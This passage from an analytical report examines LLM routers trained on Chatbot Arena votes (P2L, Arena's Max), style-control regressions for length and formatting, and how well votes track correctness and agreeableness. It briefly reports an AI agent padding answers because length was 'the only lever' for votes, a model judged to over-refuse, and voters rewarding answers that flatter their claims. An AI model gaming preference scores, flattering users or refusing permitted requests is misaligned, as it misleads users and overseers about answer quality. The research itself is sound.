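For example, a router might choose among three models that cost 1, 4 and 10 cents per answer, with an average budget of 6 cents and the middle model as the only opponent. If their coefficients on a maths prompt are −1, 0 and 1.5, their win rates against the middle model are 26.9%, 50% (against itself) and 81.8%. Without a budget, the router would always call the expensive model. Within the budget, the best it can do is call the expensive model one time in three and the middle one otherwise, which costs 6 cents on average and wins 60.6% of battles.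 Calling the expensive model five times in nine and the cheap one otherwise costs the same but wins only 57.4%. With a single budget, the router never needs to mix more than two models.

Theorem 1 of *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* shows that the same probabilities also give the router the highest possible Bradley–Terry coefficient when it is treated as a single model on the leaderboard. This is because the router's coefficient is the one a single model would need to have the same win rate against the same opponents, and a higher win rate always requires a higher coefficient. An operator can also use this relationship to estimate a router's score before releasing it. In the example, a win rate of 60.6% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.43, or about 75 Arena points more than the middle model on that prompt.

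The proof requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold for every prompt. Frick and colleagues point out that the model fails if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of coefficients can describe that cycle.

Frick and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on average cost, but their programme applies it to each prompt separately, which makes it less effective than it could be. Suppose the next prompt asks for a poem and the coefficients are 0.4, 0 and 0.1. The cheap model is the best, so the router spends 1 cent and leaves 5 cents unused. If it could carry those over, it could send every maths prompt to the expensive model and every poem to the cheap one. With equal numbers of each, this would cost 5.5 cents on average, within the budget, and the win rate on maths would rise from 60.6% to 81.8%. RouteLLM's threshold does shift spending between prompts in this way, but RouteLLM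 chooses between only two models.

Frick and colleagues tested cost-limited routing on Chatbot Arena with P2L-7B and seven models, including o1-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They set five budgets, from about 0.2 to 1.2 cents per query, and also ran the router without a limit. The router scored higher than single models of similar cost, both overall and on creative writing. The researchers estimated each model's cost from its output price and the average length of its answers on the arena. This estimate ignores that a model's answer to one prompt can be many times longer than its answer to another.

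### What P2L chose on the arena

From 19 to 27 January 2025, four P2L routers competed in arena battles as if each were an ordinary model. They could choose among 34 models and had no cost limit. Frick and colleagues collected 8,616 comparisons between the routers and public models. The best router, P2L-1.5B, scored 1,389 and ranked first on the leaderboard. The best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1,364.

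Chance probably inflated this 25-point lead, which amounts to winning about 53.6% of decided battles. If the four routers shared the comparisons equally, each had about 2,150, for a margin of error of roughly ±15 points. The highest of four such scores tends to be too high. P2L-1.5B also beat two larger versions, against the general trend, and Frick and colleagues attribute this to statistical variation. But all four routers scored above Gemini-exp-1206, so the advantage of routing doesn't depend on one lucky result.

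The best router's lead over the best single model was larger, at 51 points, when Frick and colleagues compared each competitor's score in its worst category of prompt. A router can send the prompts that one model answers badly to a different model.

P2L-7B's choices show what it had learned from the votes. These are the percentages of prompts in four categories that it sent to each model, leaving out models that it chose less than 1% of the time on average:

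| Model | Maths | Coding | Creative writing | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 14.02 | 29.63 | 37.01 | 18.48 |
| o1 | 30.84 | 18.06 | 2.26 | 2.84 |
| o1-preview | 19.63 | 8.10 | 2.26 | 7.35 |
| o1-mini | 14.95 | 28.47 | 0.28 | 12.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.90 | 6.94 | 21.75 | 22.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.87 | 3.47 | 11.02 | 5.57 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1.25 | 2.31 | 16.10 | 15.05 |
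| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 5.93 | 4.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.49 | 2.55 | 0.56 | 1.42 |

The router sent 65% of the maths prompts to OpenAI's three reasoning models, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, but less than 5% of the creative ones. It sent 16.1% of the creative prompts and 1.25% of the maths prompts to ChatGPT-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in its chat product. The router therefore used more than the overall ranking, which would have sent every prompt to Gemini-exp-1206.

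The maths column is what one would expect if the router favoured correct answers. The creative column is harder to judge, because a story has no answer key and the reader's preference is arguably what matters. The routing of prompts in no category is more troubling. These prompts probably include many everyday questions, some with a right answer, and the router sent five times as many of them to ChatGPT-4o-latest as to o1. Voters may have been right that o1's extra reasoning didn't improve these answers, or they may have liked the way ChatGPT-4o-latest wrote.

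### P2L on questions with checkable answers

Frick and colleagues also tested P2L on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions in six subjects with answers that a program can check. They used a smaller pool for this test, and their results list 14 single models. These are the scores, in percent, of two routers and five of those models:

| Subject | P2L-7B | P2L-1.5B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Athene-V2-Chat | GPT-4o (May 2024) | ChatGPT-4o-latest |
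|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 59.3 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 49.4 |
| Maths | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| Coding | 65.2 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 56.9 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| Reasoning | 50.0 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Language | 56.5 | 51.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Following instructions | 75.8 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
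| Data analysis | 56.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 51.7 |

P2L-7B came first, but it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.1 points, or about one question in 1,000. The other five versions of P2L scored between 54.9 and 58.4, below both versions of Claude and above every other single model. Frick and colleagues write that smaller versions such as P2L-1.5B "match or exceed top static models", which is generous because P2L-1.5B scored below both versions of Claude.

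Even so, P2L did much better than random routing, which would have scored about 45.9, the average of the 14 single models. RouteLLM's routers did no better than random on exam questions when trained on votes alone. P2L had more than 20 times as many votes, and it also had an easier task. Its pool included models that score 22.1 and 26.3, so a router could easily beat random routing just by knowing which models are good overall. RouteLLM's routers had to work out which questions needed GPT-4, because they were compared with random routing that called GPT-4 equally often.

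With this pool, a router can gain little on LiveBench by matching models to subjects. A router that sent every question in a subject to the model with the best score in that subject would average 60.5, only 1.3 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. Choosing a model for each question could gain more. P2L-1.5B gained more this way in maths, where it scored 55.3, higher than any single model, but it lost as much in other subjects.

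On LiveBench, ChatGPT-4o-latest scored almost ten points lower than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on arena prompts that fit no category, P2L-7B chose it more than ten times as often as the June version of Claude, and the October version received too few prompts to appear in the results. P2L-7B must have behaved differently on LiveBench. If it had sent a random 15% of the questions to ChatGPT-4o-latest and the rest to Claude, it would have scored about 57.7. So a router trained on votes can tell exam questions from ordinary conversation and favour different models for each.

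In maths, voters' preferences seem to differ slightly from correctness. P2L-7B predicts that voters would choose ChatGPT-4o-latest over the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 51.9% of the time on maths prompts, although ChatGPT-4o-latest scored five points lower in maths on LiveBench. Both differences are small, and people on the arena ask easier or different maths questions. For arithmetic alone, the prediction falls to 44.5%, which is consistent with the LiveBench scores.

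The contrast between the arena and LiveBench shows at most that ChatGPT-4o-latest, which the router favored for stories and everyday prompts, was a poor choice for questions with checkable answers, so its popularity isn't evidence of general accuracy. But the LiveBench pool left out o1 and Gemini-exp-1206, which received many of the prompts on the arena, and Frick and colleagues don't report which models P2L chose on LiveBench. LiveBench also can't show whether voters were right to prefer ChatGPT-4o-latest for creative prompts, because those prompts have no answer key.

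### Max, Arena's own router

A year after the P2L experiment, Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, turned the idea into a product, a router called Max, released on 4 February 2026. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, the router draws on more than 5 million votes, over three times as many as P2L. A test version code-named theta-hat came first on the text leaderboard, with a score of 1,500, and in all major categories, including coding, maths and expert prompts.

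Most people who use Max get a different version, which also takes waiting time into account. Models that reason at length before answering can do well in votes but keep the user waiting. Arena tested a latency-aware version under the code name arcstride, which scored 1,495 and began to answer more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Its score was only five points below theta-hat's, which by the leaderboard formula means it would win about 49.3% of decided battles between the two. According to Arena's (2026) help pages, Max at first handled only text and worked only in direct chat.

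Arena had already tried six latency-aware versions in December 2025. It reports that most were on the Pareto frontier, meaning no competitor was both faster and higher-scoring.

In May 2026 Arena extended Max to web search, images and front-end coding, and made it the default for all three in direct chat. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that in the vision arena, where prompts include images, Max sent 62% of battle prompts to a single model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Arena attributes a 12-point gain to the other 38%, which went to other models. Max finished 3 points above the best single model at the time and responded more than 20 seconds faster.

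If the 12 points are measured from gpt-5.2-chat-latest, that model was about 9 points below the best one. Max still sent it most of the prompts, likely because it was fast. The 62% is therefore weaker evidence of voters' preferences than P2L's shares, which came from a router that used only predicted votes. In front-end coding too, Arena found that Max used versions of Claude Opus 4.5 more than expected, largely because they finished sooner.

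Max came first in every arena it entered except the two for image editing, where gpt-image-2 beat it. The rankings include only models that were public and available to Max when Arena last trained and evaluated it, so newer models may have overtaken it since. In October 2026 Arena released another version of Max for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Arena claims this version performs as well as frontier models while costing 37% less than the top ones.

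Arena discloses less about Max than Frick and colleagues did about P2L. Its written announcement gives the number of votes, the scores and the gains in speed, but omits how Arena trained Max, which models were in the original pool and whether the votes were adjusted for style. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026) names Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro among the models Max could call. Max's code name, theta-hat, suggests a link with P2L, because Frick and colleagues write their trained predictor as θ̂. P2L's linear programme would also work with response time in place of cost. But Arena may have changed the method entirely in the year between P2L and Max.

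The announcement also does not give the number of battles used to calculate the score of 1,500, so it is hard to tell whether the five-point difference between the two versions of Max is more than noise.

Arena also ran Max on standard benchmarks, which it says it hadn't optimised Max for, and describes the results as "on par with the current top models". That is a modest result for a router that can call leading models itself, because it could do as well by sending every question in a benchmark to the model that is best on that benchmark. P2L shows the same pattern, with a clear lead in votes and almost none on LiveBench. The routers may have learned what people prefer and much less about which answer is right. Or one or two models may have been best on nearly all the benchmark questions, which would leave even a perfect router little to gain.

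### Training and ranking on the same kind of vote

Both P2L and Max were trained on arena votes and then did well in arena votes. This is a valid test of prediction because the prompts and votes were new, so the routers couldn't have succeeded by memorising old ones. P2L's first place is good evidence that the prompt helps to predict which model people will prefer.

A high Arena score for a router trained on Arena votes isn't evidence that its answers are better in any sense other than voter preference, because the voters' biases affect both the training data and the test. Suppose model A is right about 80% of the time on some kind of prompt and model B about 70%, but voters like B's manner enough that it wins 55% of the battles between them. A router that predicts votes perfectly will send all such prompts to B. Compared with sending them to A, this will raise the router's Arena score but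 give more of its users wrong answers. More votes won't help, since they only make the estimate of voter preference more precise.

Theorem 1 proves that the choice that wins the most votes also gives the router the highest possible place on the leaderboard, so a P2L router optimises the same number that Arena publishes as its result. Any single model can also be trained to please voters, but a router can send each kind of prompt to the model that voters like most for it. If it predicts votes well, it should therefore outrank every model in its pool. Coming first shows that the predictions work, but it doesn't mean that the router can do anything its models couldn't already do.

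Avoiding this circularity requires a measure that doesn't depend on the same votes, such as an answer key or the judgement of the people who will use the router. LiveBench provided such a measure for P2L. Since July 2026, Arena has published a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as preference, which could provide a similar check for Max.

### Arena as scorekeeper and router developer

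Arena now runs the ranking and enters its own product, Max, in it. It decides how often each competitor appears in battles, how to convert votes into scores and which corrections to apply. It can also train Max on every vote it collects, while outside developers can use only the votes it publishes. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who helped develop P2L, is Arena's co-founder and chief executive.

A further complication is that Arena ranks models made by its customers and, through Max, also decides which of those models answer its visitors' prompts. When LMArena (2026) announced a $150 million investment in January, it said that it earns revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June, according to Constantin (2026).

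There is no evidence that Arena has favoured Max or its customers' models. Voters don't know which competitor wrote an answer, and Arena has published its ranking software and the history of its leaderboards, so outsiders can check parts of the process. P2L's code is also public, and another group could train the same kind of router and test it elsewhere. Outsiders can't check Max in the same way because Arena has released no comparable description of it.

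Max may also influence the votes that train its successors. When Arena turns a direct chat into a battle, visitors favour the company whose model they were using before. If these battles include chats that Max answered, the company whose model Max chose could win extra votes, and a later version of Max trained on those votes would choose that company's models more often. To prevent this, Arena would have to correct the training data as well as its leaderboard scores.

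## Length and formatting in arena votes, and the style control correction

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although anecdotal reports favoured Claude. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, looks at battles between the two. It notes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and finds that Claude refuses slightly too many requests.

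The arena's researchers also suspected that formatting helped models win votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to keep length and formatting from counting towards a model's score.

### How the regression separates style from the model

Style control uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three are elements of Markdown, a simple notation that chat sites turn into formatted text. For each feature f, LMSYS computes a relative difference between answers A and B:

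$$d=\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

Dividing the difference in token counts by their sum makes 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a normalized difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a normalized difference of 0.33. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33, and no answer can get more than 1.

LMSYS then normalizes these differences so that the features are comparable. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, rebuilt the correction for their own voting site and describe this step as standardizing over the battles. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which a difference departs from the average. The extended regression is:

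$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here ξ is a model's coefficient, as before, and γ is the weight of a style feature. The regression estimates them all together. The sum over the four features is the style bonus, the part of A's log-odds of winning that comes from style rather than content. When the answers don't differ in style, the bonus is practically zero, which leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

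If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as another, their battles alone couldn't show whether voters preferred the model or the length. In practice, the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. It then applies the same weight to the usual length difference between the two models.

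LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone, and published these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect when the regression includes all four features. When length is left out, the three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211 instead of 0.074, probably because longer answers usually contain more formatting, so the formatting coefficients include part of length's effect. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression and is a poor estimate of the effect of a heading or a list by itself.

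### From a length difference to a win probability

Suppose model A answers a prompt in 600 tokens and model B in 300. The relative difference is 300 divided by 900, or 0.33. LMSYS's post doesn't give the standard deviation of this feature, so assume for the example that it is also 0.33 and that the average is zero. This makes z equal to 1. If the models have equal coefficients and the answers have the same formatting, A's chance of winning is:

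$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}}\approx 0.562$$

Writing twice as much is thus associated with winning 56.2% of decided battles instead of 50%. Changing the assumed standard deviation moves this figure only moderately, to 58.2% at 0.25 and 55.2% at 0.4.

A bonus of 0.249 is worth about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, more than the best P2L router's 25-point lead. A bonus that size can also change which model is favored. If B leads A by 30 points after style control, B should win 54.3% of their battles when their answers are equally long, but only 48.1% when A's answers are twice as long.

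### Which models rose and fell

These are the ranks of ten models in August 2024, before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
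| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell furthest, while Claude 3 Opus rose six places. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

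Formatting has small coefficients, but controlling for it moved some models further in the rankings than controlling for length did. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eighth. Controlling for formatting alone moved Opus to eighth and GPT-4o-mini to 11th. A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficient and how unusual its answers are, and these two models' answers were probably more unusual in formatting than in length.

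ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version of the ranking, so its popularity in August 2024 evidently didn't come from length and Markdown alone. Voters either preferred its content or liked something about its manner that the four features don't measure. This is relevant to P2L because its largest router later often chose a model of that name, though OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

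### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and was instructed to ignore the visitor's messages. Its classification errors would carry over into the results.

Length was still the largest factor, with a coefficient of 0.238, close to the 0.249 of eight months earlier. The coefficients for tone were much smaller, ranging from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, with neutral answers at −0.026. The emoji coefficient was −0.004 and stayed near zero when Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression. Voters therefore don't seem to have rewarded emoji themselves, though they may have liked the cheerful tone that often goes with them.

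With this larger set of features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues attribute these changes to the strong stylistic and emotional appeal of the first two models and Claude's more subdued manner.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each tone beat each of the others. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers won 65% against negative ones, which they explain with prompts such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants an insult. These percentages aren't adjusted for which model wrote the answer. If the better models of early 2025 also wrote more cheerfully, part of the 64% is due to their quality rather than their tone.

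### When style control became the default

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LMArena relaunched its site that month and listed style control as a feature in the announcement, but did not mention a change of default. Arena's public record of changes starts in July 2025, so it does not cover May.

An entry from 26 August 2025 fits the date. Arena had noticed that style affected votes on web search differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the Bradley–Terry model without style control the default for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. Arena wouldn't have needed this exception if style control hadn't already been the default.

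The text leaderboard's November 2026 scores are therefore probably style-controlled, as is Max's score of 1,500 if Arena took it from the default view. A router trained on the raw votes still learns the style bonus.

### New estimates from a smaller arena

Other arenas have since adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a style control step for the company's ranking and an analysis of how style affects preferences. Huang and colleagues give the most recent estimates, from two rounds of voting in October 2026.

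The study tested whether AI agents can train useful language models. Ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants in anonymous battles, using Arena's four voting options. NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant made from that base model, served as a reference. For the second round, each agent got the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it.

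The first round brought 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, of which 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had had time to read both answers. The second brought 1,444, of which 1,319 passed. Huang and colleagues left out battles with web search when they calculated the ratings, so the estimates rest on 795 and 1,096 votes. These are their coefficients, with 95% intervals, next to those from the main arena:

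| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

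The length coefficient more than doubled between the rounds, but the intervals overlap and both include LMSYS's value of 0.249, so the three estimates may well reflect the same preference. For lists, LMSYS's coefficient of 0.031 lies below both intervals. Huang and colleagues counted list items, so their voters either cared more about lists or compared models whose use of lists differed more.

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Like the percentages for tone, these figures also reflect differences in quality between the models. The regression's estimate for length is smaller, and in this round it is not distinguishable from zero.

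Style control removed NVIDIA Instruct's lead in both rounds. In the first round, NVIDIA Instruct scored 1,182 without the correction, 21 points more than the model trained by GPT-6 Astra, and 1,094 with it, compared with 1,095 for the Astra-trained model. But the original lead was small, and the interval for NVIDIA Instruct's corrected rating runs from 990 to 1,200, partly because the model joined only on the third day. The evidence is clearer in the second round, where NVIDIA Instruct was 93 points ahead of the Astra-trained model before the correction and 7 points behind it afterwards.

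Visitors nevertheless preferred NVIDIA Instruct. In a short extra round, it won 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. The equal ratings predict how the two models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting, which they didn't. Someone who wants to know which model people will vote for needs the uncorrected score.

### Style that the four features miss

Style control corrects only for the four features in its regression, which don't include tables, tone, a confident manner or GPT-4o-mini's line breaks. If voters reward one of these, the effect stays in the model's coefficient and looks like quality, except where the feature correlates with length or Markdown. LMSYS suggests adding words associated with refusals to the regression. But someone has to notice or suspect a bias before the regression can correct for it, as Arena did in 2026 with the votes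 from direct chats.

A leaderboard's style control uses a single weight per feature for every prompt. Voters might like long answers when they ask for an essay but dislike them when they ask for the date of an event. The regression would then estimate an average preference, so the correction would remove too little of the length bonus from essays and penalise long answers to simple questions, which had gained nothing from their length. Arena's experience with web search shows that such differences exist, and they matter especially for routers.

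The first round of *RSI Arena* provides a rough check on how much of the length effect the correction removes. Across the ten agent-trained models, the rank correlation between rating and median answer length was 0.78 without style control and 0.72 with it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the models had the same order on both measures.) Models that wrote longer answers still tended to get higher ratings after the correction. Either the regression left some of the voters' preference for length in the ratings, or those models really were better.

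### Length that carries content

LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may win votes because they are better. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps before answering makes a model's answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression has no measure of correctness, so when voters choose such an answer for being right, it counts their votes as evidence that they like length.

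Such votes raise the length coefficient, which lowers the style-controlled score of every model that writes at length. Suppose half of the 0.249 reflects a taste for length itself and half reflects better content. A model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose 43 points under style control, about 22 of which it had earned with useful content.

The error can also go the other way. A model may ramble when it doesn't know the answer, and voters may reject its response. This would lower the length coefficient, so style control would remove too little of the advantage that length gives on other prompts.

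Some very short answers in *RSI Arena* were probably poor because they were short. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest rating in the first round, and 21% of its answers were under 150 characters. Huang and colleagues conclude that people preferred complete and detailed answers. Style control nonetheless raised the model's rating by 91 points, as if much of its disadvantage came from presentation.

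If style control removed only superficial advantages, the corrected ratings should agree better with benchmark measures of capability. In the first round, the rank correlation between the ratings and progress on 12 benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second round, style control raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30. With only ten models, neither change means much, so there is little reason here to think that the corrected ratings are a better guide to capability.

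### What happens when answers change

All these regressions use answers as the models wrote them, so they don't show how votes would change if someone added headings to an answer or cut it to half its length. LMSYS calls its analysis observational for this reason and announced plans for randomized trials of length and formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about sentiment control the following April.

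The second round of *RSI Arena* comes closer to such a trial, because some agents deliberately changed the length of their models' answers. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged longer answers through its model's standing instructions and its training data. The two largest changes in length that Huang and colleagues describe went in opposite directions:

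| Model trained by | Median length, first round | Median length, second round | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct, uncorrected | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 tokens | 508 tokens | −386 to −81 | −207 to −35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 tokens | 305 tokens | −21 to −93 | +1 to +7 |

The Astra-trained model lost 72 points on NVIDIA Instruct in the uncorrected ratings when its answers became shorter, but none in the corrected ratings. This result is expected if style control works and the shorter answers were just as good. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 305 points uncorrected and 172 corrected. If the correction is accurate, more than half of that gain was real improvement, which is plausible for a model that had often answered in a few words.

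Length wasn't the only thing that changed, though. Both agents had also retrained their models, and the visitors and their questions were different. Another model, trained by Step 5 Preview, gained 98 points in the style-controlled comparison while its answers stayed about the same length.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the experiment controlled the answers more directly, it is stronger evidence than a regression would be that presentation can outweigh accuracy, although an answer that is too short may also leave out something the reader needs.

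The effect of formatting alone would be fairly easy to test on an arena. A program could add or remove headings and bold type in randomly chosen answers before voters see them, without changing the wording. Length is harder to isolate because voters may find the additional text in a longer answer useful.

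## How far votes track correctness, agreeableness and refusals

A preference for long or well-formatted answers would do a router little harm if voters still noticed which answer was right. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS tested whether they did in 2024 by having experts judge the same battles as visitors. They drew 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, a small open model, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

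### Agreement with experts

Voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. LMSYS considers these rates high. But GPT-4-Turbo was much the better model, and two people who both usually prefer the same model will often agree by chance. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of its battles with Llama, and one expert chose it in 89.4%. If their judgments were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree in 74.6% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The same calculation for every pair of judges gives these figures:

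| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13b | Experts 1 and 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Experts 1 and 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

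The chance figures are rough because they ignore ties, and the actual rates have margins of error of up to seven points. Even so, much of the agreement evidently comes from a shared opinion that GPT-4-Turbo is better. That is enough to rank the models, but a router also has to identify the prompts on which the weaker model does just as well. On those judgments, the votes matched the experts' verdicts much less closely than a 75% agreement rate suggests.

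The experts also disagreed with each other, which LMSYS attributes mostly to prompts with no single right answer. LMSYS estimates the remaining gap between voters and experts at 5 to 10 points, and thinks most of it comes from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Nearly all of the gap comes from the Llama battles. In the GPT-3.5 battles, voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

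These results may no longer hold. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses arena votes, many of them on unchanged models, to argue that people now judge language models by higher standards. The models have also improved, so their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot than Llama-2-13b's were.

Surge AI reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a much harsher estimate. Surge sells human annotation to AI developers, so it competes with Arena and has an interest in the result. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, or whether a reviewer who preferred a tie counted as disagreeing. If reviewers had to pick one of the two answers, 52% would mean that voters did slightly worse than a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with LMSYS's figures.

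Surge's two examples are more informative than its percentage. In one battle, the visitor preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at the moment Dorothy first sees the Emerald City, although she says it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a short calculation would have exposed the mistake.

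Surge believes visitors skim for two seconds and pick the answer that looks more confident. Two examples can't show how often that happens, but they fit Wu and Aji's experiment, in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

### Answers that agree with the visitor

Arena visitors who state an opinion in a prompt also judge the answers to it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether these visitors favor answers that agree with them. They sampled up to 50,000 battles and kept the 12,759 in which the visitor had made at least one claim, for example about a fact, a moral question or their own work. They then used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to grade both answers on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the visitor to explicitly endorsing their view.

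The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in 51.8%. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. Some of this preference is justified, since a good answer agrees with a visitor who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had Gemini assess whether each claim was valid. It flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and answers that strongly challenged a valid one.

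In 8.5% of battles, exactly one of the two answers wrongly challenged the visitor, and visitors chose the other answer in 74% of these. In 19.7% of battles, exactly one answer wrongly left a claim unchallenged, and visitors chose that answer in 55% of these. There were about 2,500 of these battles, so chance is unlikely to explain the 55%. Visitors would tend to vote in both of these ways if they believed their own claims and didn't check either answer.

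Bhattacharjee and colleagues made the same measurements on two other collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four answers at a time, in a project designed to capture diverse values. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

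| Claim in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

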